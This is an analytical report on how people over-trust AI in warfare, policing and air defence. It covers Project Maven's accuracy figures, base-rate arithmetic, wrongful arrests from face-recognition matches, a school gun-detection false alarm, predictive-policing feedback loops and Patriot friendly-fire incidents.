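Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times later reported. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

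Some people who worked on Maven expected much more. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, quotes one team member as saying, "The machine can't be worse than a human". He was talking about friendly fire, which the 2024 figures don't measure, but the machine clearly could be worse at recognising objects.

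*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, gives newer figures from the book. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against Afghanistan's dusty ground. In Ukraine, the software performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. The models became much better at finding tanks after engineers retrained them on new satellite images, so poor initial results in a new place may be temporary.

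The US Air Force had a similar surprise in 2021 with an experimental program for recognising missiles. Developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When they gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence score was 90%, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An official who trusted that score would have expected 10 errors in 100 detections and got about 75. Even an official with no optimism bias could make this mistake, because the score itself was badly calibrated.

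Evolv marketed its surveillance scanners as able to find weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, but they fell short in a 2024 police trial at New York subway stations. The 2,749 scans found 12 knives and no guns and raised 118 false alarms, so only about 9% of alerts were for weapons. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused the company of making false claims about its scanners. Although the claims themselves look like overselling, optimism may explain why customers believed them.

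A system's overall accuracy figure can obscure most of the decline in its performance between testing and field use. Suppose a developer tests software on 10,000 vehicles, half of them missile launchers and half lorries. The software flags 90% of the launchers and 2% of the lorries as launchers. In the field, only 100 of every 10,000 vehicles are launchers. Bad weather and unfamiliar terrain also reduce the share of launchers it flags to 60% and raise the share of lorries it flags to 10%.

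| 10,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | False alerts | Overall accuracy | Share of alerts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, half are launchers | 4,500 | 100 | 94% | 98% |
| Field, if the software did as well as in the test | 90 | 198 | 98% | 31% |
| Field, as it actually performs | 60 | 990 | 90% | 6% |

Overall accuracy falls by only four percentage points between the first row and the last, because most vehicles in the field are lorries and the software still correctly clears 90% of them. But an alert that was almost certainly right in the test is almost certainly wrong in the field. Even a buyer who allowed for the rarity of launchers would have expected only a fifth as many false alerts.

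Nobody can do this calculation for Maven from the published figures, which include the share of objects it identified correctly but not the rate at which it labels harmless things as threats.

### Counting on the human reviewer

Officials often answer doubts about accuracy by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, discussing the service's battle-network programmes, expected human operators to act as a kind of safety net by second-guessing AI systems. He sensibly limited this to uses narrow enough for people to know roughly what the right answer looks like.

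Wide-area searches for targets rarely meet that condition. Long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, it would produce 4,000 false detections in a district 20 kilometres by 20. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 11 hours to reject them all. One officer, describing to Manson how he approved detections, said "Accept. Accept. Accept." The detections may have been correct, but his account doesn't suggest that he questioned them much.

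The reviewer and the software can also fail together, because when the software makes more errors than expected, reviewers have less time to catch each one. In the launcher example, a buyer who expected 288 alerts and allowed a minute for each would have staffed the desk for just under five hours of work. The actual 1,050 alerts would take 17 and a half hours to review at that rate.

People also have fewer chances to notice a mistake. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used to have humans at six steps between finding a target and reporting the result. After Maven arrived, people kept two of those steps, deciding to act and taking the action, as Manson explains in *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). They supervise a third, and software carries out the rest. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says it is not enough to promise that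 a human will always decide, because it matters whether people have time to decide and whether they would doubt the machine before themselves.

### Assuming the data are current

Even perfect image recognition can't correct a database that lists a building under its former use. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which had recently moved. One American map showed the new location, but others didn't. Someone who was worried tried to telephone but couldn't reach the right person in time. AI played no part in that error. The section on target lists examines the same kind of error in the 2026 strike on a school at Minab in Iran.

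When planners assume that their target records are still accurate, faster software can lead them to hit more wrong sites. If 2% of the entries in a target database become wrong each year and nobody checks them for five years, about 10% will be out of date. A staff that strikes ten of those targets a day will hit about one wrong site, while a staff that strikes 1,000 will hit nearly 100, even though the planners in both cases are equally optimistic about their records. Connected systems could also make the checks faster. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each entry with public maps.

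### Scaling up after early success

Special operations troops in Somalia disconnected the first version of Maven in 2017 because they found it useless. Even after they started using it again, more than half its detections were wrong. They changed their minds about it partly because it spotted someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Another time, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the target area before a drone strike. When the team ran the same video through Maven, it detected him in under a second.

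During the war in Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps passed on as many as 267 possible targets in a day with Maven's help, and the software spread throughout the US armed forces. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the agency that runs Maven's imagery models, spoke of an "unchained phase" of AI adoption, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Maven had more than 20,000 users, four times as many as in March 2024, but his agency had accredited only two imagery models for accuracy, reliability and security, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. The accreditation scheme was new, so the other models may still have been tested, but use was growing much faster than one of the main checks on it.

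The war with Iran is the largest test of the belief that early results will last. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the US commander reportedly said by July 2026, after many thousands of strikes, that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the outcome surprised them.

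If they were surprised, they had expected a better result. But Feldstein is judging them from outside, and a war can fall short of expectations for many reasons unrelated to software. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for advocates' further claim that Maven reduces harm to civilians.

### Explanations other than optimism

An AI system can perform worse in the field than in testing even when nobody involved in selecting it is biased. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. As an extreme case, suppose all 1,500 were right 60% of the time and the team tested each on 100 images. By luck alone, the best two dozen would average about 72% in the test, then fall back to 60% in the field. Real algorithms differ in quality, so the drop would be smaller, but anyone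 who chooses algorithms by test score should expect one.

Commanders may also accept errors knowingly. Manson reports an argument inside the US military that algorithms need less accuracy in a war at sea, where a miss lands in water, than in a city. In Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, John Arquilla blames the Air Force's obsession with a high tempo of operations. A commander who values speed above accuracy could have a realistic view of the error rate.

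Sometimes nobody knows an AI system's error rate because nobody checks its answers afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that this lack of checking is the biggest risk. People who don't know the error rate then make the same decision as people who underestimate it.

A better test would give officials the same test reports for their own system and a similar one run by another unit, then ask them to predict each system's error rate. If they consistently underestimated their own system's error rate but predicted the other's accurately, optimism bias would be the best explanation. None of the cases above includes such forecasts.

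### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting predicts how well a project will go from how well similar projects went. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases, collects their results, and starts from the typical result. She then adjusts that estimate only if she has good evidence that the new case is different.

Most of the evidence for reference class forecasting comes from construction and other large projects. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with common alternatives on real projects and found that it predicted both cost and time best. Intelligence-style forecasts offer some support too. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang and colleagues gave volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament less than an hour of training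 in comparison classes and other techniques. Those volunteers were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters on a standard score, but the improvement can't be attributed to comparison classes alone.

The choice of reference class matters a great deal for AI. For a military model moving to new terrain, earlier models that made such a move are a much closer match than the face-matching gates at airports, which work very well and which an official might think of. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth explains that a traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture at these gates, while the objects his analysts look for fill a minute fraction of theirs. The military models that went from Afghanistan to the Philippines kept three-sevenths of their success rate. A planner whose software scores 80% in the desert should therefore start from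 an estimate of about 34% for its first weeks in the jungle.

That is a crude forecast from a single move, and journalists tend to report the worst falls. A proper reference class would include the results of every such move, successful or not, and the armed forces would have to keep and share those records.

### Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team to imagine, before a project is approved, that it has already failed badly. Everyone writes down the reasons alone, and the group then compares lists and changes the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to speak. Someone who would hesitate to criticise a general's new system can list its faults when everyone has been told to.

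The evidence for pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, is thinner than the evidence for reference classes. *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that treating an event as certain, instead of merely possible, led people to give more specific reasons for it. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 people assessed a plan for a flu epidemic, and a pre-mortem lowered their confidence in it more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Neither experiment measured whether the resulting plans worked better, and lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident.

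The method probably helps most when the team includes people who have used the equipment. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson complains that armed forces too often learn about the worst cases in the field. Her example is a targeting device whose battery ran out in Afghanistan in 2001. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own position, and the strike hit the American troops who had called it in. A soldier who had changed the battery would be more likely to think of that risk than a procurement official.

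## Errors in surveillance from face matches, weapon alerts and risk scores

Armed forces keep most records of their AI errors secret, but police errors often reach the courts, where lawyers can obtain search results, body-camera footage and officers' testimony. With those records, it is sometimes possible to tell whether someone trusted a machine too much or whether the error came from a bad photograph, a missed message or skewed data.

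### Why a face search finds lookalikes

The London cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, but detectives in the United States more often start with a picture of an unknown suspect. The software compares the picture with a gallery of known faces, often mug shots, and ranks the most similar ones in a candidate list. Unless it applies a strict similarity threshold, it will produce a list even when the suspect isn't in the gallery. Brooke Lima, a public defender in St Louis, called one such program "a search engine that is determined to give you a result" in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

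The St Louis program searches more than 250,000 mug shots. Suppose that one person in 50,000 looks enough like the culprit in a blurry still to pass for him, and that there is a 50% chance the culprit's own photo is among the mug shots. The search will turn up about five innocent lookalikes, plus the culprit half the time. A detective who picks one of these faces at random will be right about 8% of the time.

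The same resemblance would be strong evidence against a suspect police had found another way. If only ten people had a key to a burgled office, the chance that one of the innocent keyholders happened to look like the man on the camera would be less than 1 in 5,000. A match from a search of a quarter of a million faces is much weaker evidence, because the search picks people out for looking like him.

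The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2018 that the best face-matching algorithms failed to find a person who was in a large gallery in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. But even a better algorithm can't find someone who isn't in the gallery, and the tests used much better photographs than detectives often have. An expert at New York University told the Post that nobody had independently tested accuracy in ordinary police use, where the surveillance stills are poor and an officer chooses from a list. Federal tests in 2019 also found that some algorithms were up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as they were to misidentify white men.

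The person choosing from the list may not catch the error. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people lists of eight faces that a passport-screening system had selected. Participants made errors on more than half the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily at work did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

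### How a match label shifts a comparison

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 paid volunteers to rate 12 difficult pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a verdict, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or a human reviewer. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one verdict and the rest saw the opposite, so half the verdicts were wrong.

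The labels shifted people's judgements by a full step on the scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched. But people who saw labels could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well as people who didn't. Howard and colleagues conclude that the volunteers still paid attention to the faces but needed less resemblance to call a pair a match.

A one-step rise in certainty matters a great deal when the reviewer is judging lookalikes. Suppose that, without a label, a reviewer would feel at least "mostly certain" that 10 of 100 lookalikes were the person sought, and "somewhat certain" about another 20. If officers need to be mostly certain before they act, they could act against 10 wrong people. If a "same person" label on every picture raised every rating by one step, they could act against 30.

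In one experiment, volunteers said they trusted computers more than people to identify someone, but a human's verdict influenced them as much as a computer's. This is evidence that people defer to an earlier verdict whether it comes from a person or a machine. A second officer who knows that a colleague has confirmed a match may therefore be more likely to confirm it too, which would make rules that require two people to verify a match less effective.

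*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people in an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann followed on-screen labels even after being told to ignore them. In the paper's own study, people relied on the software more when they had less time, which adds to the mixed evidence on haste. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that labels had more influence when the faces wore masks. Suspects in surveillance footage often have covered faces too.

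A face-matching aid can do more good than harm. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that such an aid helped people notice rare pairs that did not match, though it could also bias them. Carragher and Hancock (2023), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, gave people the answers of a system that was right more than 90% of the time. With its help they became more accurate than people working alone, but never as accurate as the system by itself. They over-relied on the system by accepting many of its errors, and under-relied on it by overruling many of its correct answers.

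### Arrests on a match alone

American police rules commonly treat a face match as a lead that officers must corroborate. The Washington Post identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of those 23 departments had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

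Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested four people on uncorroborated face matches, and one of them pleaded guilty to theft, so such arrests aren't always wrongful. The Post reported eight known wrongful arrests nationwide, and by June 2026 the count had reached at least 15, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Few departments keep records of their searches, and most states don't explicitly require police to disclose them, so the true number is probably higher and nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts.

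Christopher Gatlin's case, which the Post investigated, began with an assault on a security guard at a train station near St Louis. The victim had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. After months without a suspect, Detective Matthew Shute uploaded a still of one attacker, whose hood and surgical mask hid part of his face. The facial recognition software returned several names, and Shute built a case against one of them, Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent link to the scene.

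The program's manual required a high-quality image, and the city's policy warned officers not to base any decision on the result alone. Gatlin owned a truck and rarely took the train. Police first approached him eight months after the attack, when he could no longer prove where he had been.

The detectives showed the victim six photographs instead of finding evidence that didn't depend on Gatlin's face. He put Gatlin's in the discard pile and said of another man, "I want to say it's him." The detectives didn't immediately accept that answer, and the victim began to waver between the two men. Detective Matthew Welle then encouraged him to picture both in a stocking cap. The victim chose Gatlin and looked at Welle, who said "Okay!" and told him to sign the photograph.

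That signature was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor during a conditional release. In February 2024, a judge watched the recording of the line-up and threw out the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Shute admitted in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. St Louis County police say they train officers to find independent evidence and require a supervisor to review such cases.

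Even a properly run line-up would have added little. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police may in effect trick a witness by including someone whom software chose because he looks like the culprit. If a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds that a suspect is guilty by 16. But the witness might pick a close lookalike 60% of the time, in which case being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.33. In the example of the 250,000 mug shots, that raises the chance that police have the right man from 8% to about 11%. A detective who treated the witness as independent evidence would put the chance at 59%.

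The detectives in Gatlin's case looked for corroboration instead of simply believing the computer, but they then steered an unsure witness towards the name they already had. This is better described as confirmation bias than as automation bias. The judge thought one of them had been overzealous in trying to solve the crime.

### Evidence that police had and set aside

Automation bias better explains an arrest in Reno, Nevada, where police had evidence against the face match. In September 2023 a casino's face-matching system identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer, Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant about the discrepancy,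 and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints.

Jager explained the documents away by suspecting a conspiracy with someone at the state's motor vehicle department, much as the army analysts in the 1989 experiment dismissed unwelcome reports as enemy deception. He said he had made many arrests on such matches before, possibly hundreds. Anyone with that experience could stop checking the matches. In 2026 he testified that the arrest should never have happened and took full responsibility.

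Police in New Jersey also arrested Nijeer Parks on a face match in 2019, even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene clearly pointed to someone else, according to documents from his lawsuit. The town later paid him $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

Police accused Robert Dillon, a Florida man, of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's, but they could have found most of the evidence against that accusation with a few phone calls. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that an officer photographed the restaurant's security screen with his phone and that an investigator searched for a match using those grainy pictures. A police report put the match at 93%, which may have been only a similarity score.

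The suspect had picked up food ordered in advance, probably through an account with a name and payment card, and the manager knew him as a regular customer. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. According to the lawsuit, police never asked McDonald's for the order records or looked for footage of the man's earlier visits. The investigator checked licence-plate cameras and found no record of Dillon's vehicles in the town around the time of the crime, but continued to pursue him. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Dillon's lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work that day.

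The face match was correct in one of the Post's eight cases. Jason Vernau, a medical entrepreneur, was the man in the bank's video, but he was cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque. Police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, and an investigator at the bank had sent them the wrong clip. Even a perfect algorithm would have led police to Vernau, but they could have cleared him by checking the time of the transaction.

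In July 2025, federal marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that her lawsuit accuses the detective of relying on a Clearview AI match without corroborating it. Her case makes it harder to dismiss an early wrongful arrest in Detroit as an isolated mistake, as supporters of police facial recognition did, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group that represented the man arrested there.

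Police have also used facial recognition successfully, for example to help identify people who attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Federal investigators backed up the matches with phone location data and social media posts, and the wider investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. The prosecutor responsible for Florence, Kentucky, told the Post that he trusted officers to use common sense when they identified suspects. But in November 2026 a federal judge allowed another man's wrongful-arrest suit against a detective from the same town to proceed. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

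### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

In Baltimore County, Maryland, armed police responded to a false AI alert that human reviewers had already correctly rejected. The county's schools use software from Omnilert to search camera footage for objects that look like guns. The school board approved a $2.66 million contract in August 2023, when no other company had bid, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023). Omnilert said at the time that its product had never faced an active shooter but had found guns where they shouldn't be on "countless occasions".

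On 20 October 2025 the software flagged a bag of Doritos that Taki Allen, aged 16, was holding outside Kenwood High School while he waited for a lift home from football practice. The software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a lawsuit by Allen and three friends that Matthews describes in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). The table combines the official timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) with the dispatch time from the lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

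| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert after its own staff have reviewed the image |
| 7.05–7.06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local station |
| 7.21 p.m. | Police send officers |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

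According to the complaint, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. The officers found no weapon.

Omnilert's reviewers were the only people in this sequence who clearly accepted a wrong output. A company spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that most people would still see a gun in the picture. Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of crisps. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers also decided the object looked more like a bag, though by then they knew Allen was unarmed. The 90% score may have swayed Omnilert's reviewers, but the company says it sends on anything that could be a firearm, and reviewers who follow that rule will pass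 on many doubtful images even without bias.

The two school officials and the sergeant did what a human check is meant to do. They recognised a crisp packet and cancelled the alert within two minutes, even though both the software and the company's reviewers had endorsed it.

The principal then reported the original alert without knowing it had been cancelled, according to the state's inspector general for education, whose findings The Banner reports. She had opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. A user doing this on a phone could miss the separate text announcing a cancellation. She also tried to reach the safety staff. The students' lawyer, however, told WMAR-2 News in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that she overrode the cancellation. Automation bias would be more plausible if she knew that trained reviewers had found no gun and still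 called the police because of the alert, but the inspector general's account doesn't support that.

She seems to have doubted the alert herself. Her message to the school's police officer said that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*. That doubt was lost as the message was passed on, and the officers who arrived were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

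Fifteen people had received the alert, including ten in the police department. Three reviewers cancelled it, one of them a police sergeant, but the responding officers hadn't seen the cancellation. The lawsuit also alleges that the officers had the picture and failed to look at it before drawing their guns. The principal had passed on a screenshot, which would not change when someone cancelled the alert. Most of what went wrong after 7.06 p.m. was therefore due to communication and design.

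The inspector general recommended sending alerts to fewer people, training twice a year and an app that shows everyone the alert in the same form. Charles County, also in Maryland, already sends its alerts only to security staff because, its safety director said, "Principals are not security experts." Baltimore County accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators and police partners. Omnilert apologised to the students in November 2026 and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The students want a court to stop the county using the system until it has better procedures.

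They also allege that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false. Matthews explains that the inspector general's figures don't quite support that. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert's staff forwarded required a call to the police, but some of the rest were replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. The staff had already filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, so fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags led to a justified call.

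Such a low rate can justify having trained staff review an alert, but not sending armed officers directly. Schools also worry about missed weapons. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to detect the gunman's pistol. If the software did miss the pistol, the human reviewers had no alert to check.

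The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which looks for objects and doesn't consider a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather asks whether the principal would have called the police about a group of white boys. The inspector general's finding can't answer that question because it is about the software, not the principal's decision.

### How patrols can create their own evidence

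Predictive policing software estimates where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Place-based software divides a city into small areas, scores each one using past crime records and suggests where to patrol. Those records depend partly on where police patrolled before, so an early imbalance in patrols can sustain itself.

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 street drug deals a year, and every patrol discovers ten of them. Out of habit, the police start with six patrols in North and four in South. Each year, the software then moves one patrol to the district with more recorded offences.

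| Year | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Deals recorded in North | Deals recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 10 |

By the fourth year, North seems to have nine times as much drug dealing as South, though the dealing itself hasn't changed. If the software instead divided patrols in proportion to the records, the split would stay at six to four, and each year's figures would seem to justify it. This can happen even if nobody trusts the software too much. But a commander who takes the growing gap as proof that the first patrols were in the right place makes the same error as the analyst who counted one informant's report twice.

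Dividing the number of records in each district by the number of patrols there would reveal the mistake, because every patrol finds ten deals in either district. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) proposes a similar correction that gives less weight to incidents that police discover in heavily patrolled areas.

Including crimes that residents report also weakens the loop. If residents of each district reported 200 burglaries a year, and the software counted these along with the drug deals, North would have 260 records in the first year and South 240. A proportional split would then give North 52% of the patrols, and the next year's records would reduce its share to about 50.4%. PredPol, once the best-known American vendor, said it excluded drug offences and relied on crimes that victims reported. This approach addresses the problem in this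 example, but it works less well if people in one district are more reluctant to call the police.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug records. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was roughly equal. Oakland never used the system this way, so the study shows a risk in the data, not an actual outcome. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, studied real patrols in Los Angeles. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts' maps. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. The comparison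 also can't detect a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared.

### Whether officers follow the scores, and whether the scores work

Officers often ignore predictions. Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, observed police and court staff who resisted predictive tools by dragging their feet, gaming them or criticising them openly. In Plainfield, New Jersey, a police captain told reporters that his department had hardly used PredPol's software, if at all. Sankin and Mattu (2023), in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, checked 23,631 of the software's predictions for the town and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime in type, place and time.

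That success rate, under 0.5%, is weaker evidence against the software than it seems, because few crimes happen in any one small area during a single shift. A fair test would compare the software's predictions with an analyst's map or with areas chosen at random. Still, an officer who went to a marked area expecting a crime would almost never find one, and would have good reason to stop going.

Field trials of predictive policing have produced mixed results. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), Mohler and colleagues, several of them connected with PredPol, reported that the company's algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, and that patrols following it cut crime by an average of 7.4%. A RAND trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) found no significant reduction in property crime, partly because some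 commanders did not carry out the programme as planned. In *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2021), Ratcliffe and colleagues found 31% less property crime than expected where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but those areas had so little crime that this could have been chance. Unmarked cars had no clear effect. Overall, the evidence suggests that visible patrols in well-chosen places may help, but it does not suggest that an algorithm chooses those places much better than a competent analyst.

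Scores for individuals have a weaker record. Chicago's police compiled a list of the people they considered most likely to be involved in gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared 426 people on an early version with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had little guidance on how to use the list, and the researchers suspected that some used it to find suspects after shootings. If so, a high score would have helped produce the arrests that seemed to confirm it. Chicago's police replied that later versions were much more accurate, but the department dropped the programme in 2019.

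Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, but crime prediction has continued elsewhere. The Dutch police extended a place-based system to the whole country in 2017. In Britain, Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 32 police forces that had used tools to predict where crime would occur and 11 that had used tools to assess individuals. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that data help forces make the best use of limited resources. The British government wants a national crime-prediction map by 2030.

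Spanish police accept scores far more readily than the officers in Plainfield did. Their VioGén system, which the government replaced with a second version in 2025, rates the danger to women who report violence by a partner. An audit by the research group Eticas found that officers kept the software's rating about 95% of the time. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024) describes a woman whom the system rated as low risk seven weeks before her death. A government review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed found that it had rated 55 of the victims as at low or negligible risk.

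The ratings may still have been informative despite those deaths. If 90% of the women assessed had received low or negligible ratings, the remaining 10% would account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman in that group would have been about seven times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower rating. The 95% agreement could reflect automation bias, but officers may also have examined each case and agreed with the rating. Still, an officer who stops asking questions because the rating is low may miss what the form left out, leaving the woman with less protection.

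## Errors in air defence and autonomous weapons

A detective has days to check a doubtful face match, but an air-defence crew may have a minute to identify an approaching object, and may die if it wrongly decides that a missile is harmless. In 2003, US Army batteries using Patriot, a system from the 1980s, shot down two friendly aircraft after the army had spent years teaching crews to trust it. In 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner that they reported as descending, although the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing.

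### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, their screen showed an object coming straight at them, marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

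The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The battery got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. All coalition aircraft over Iraq also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery didn't have them loaded. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

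Patriot's computer classifies an object by comparing its flight path and other features with stored criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. A US Central Command report quoted by FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained.

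This is a weak example of automation bias in the crew, because they had little evidence against the computer's classification. They checked for a transponder signal and got no reply, which seemed to confirm the threat. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture, which might have shown that the aircraft was friendly. There is a much stronger case for automation bias in the people who wrote the criteria and the training.

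### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they couldn't fire until someone made them ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied the shootdowns for the army.

In early April, Patriot radars working close together produced a "ghost track", a false ballistic missile on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

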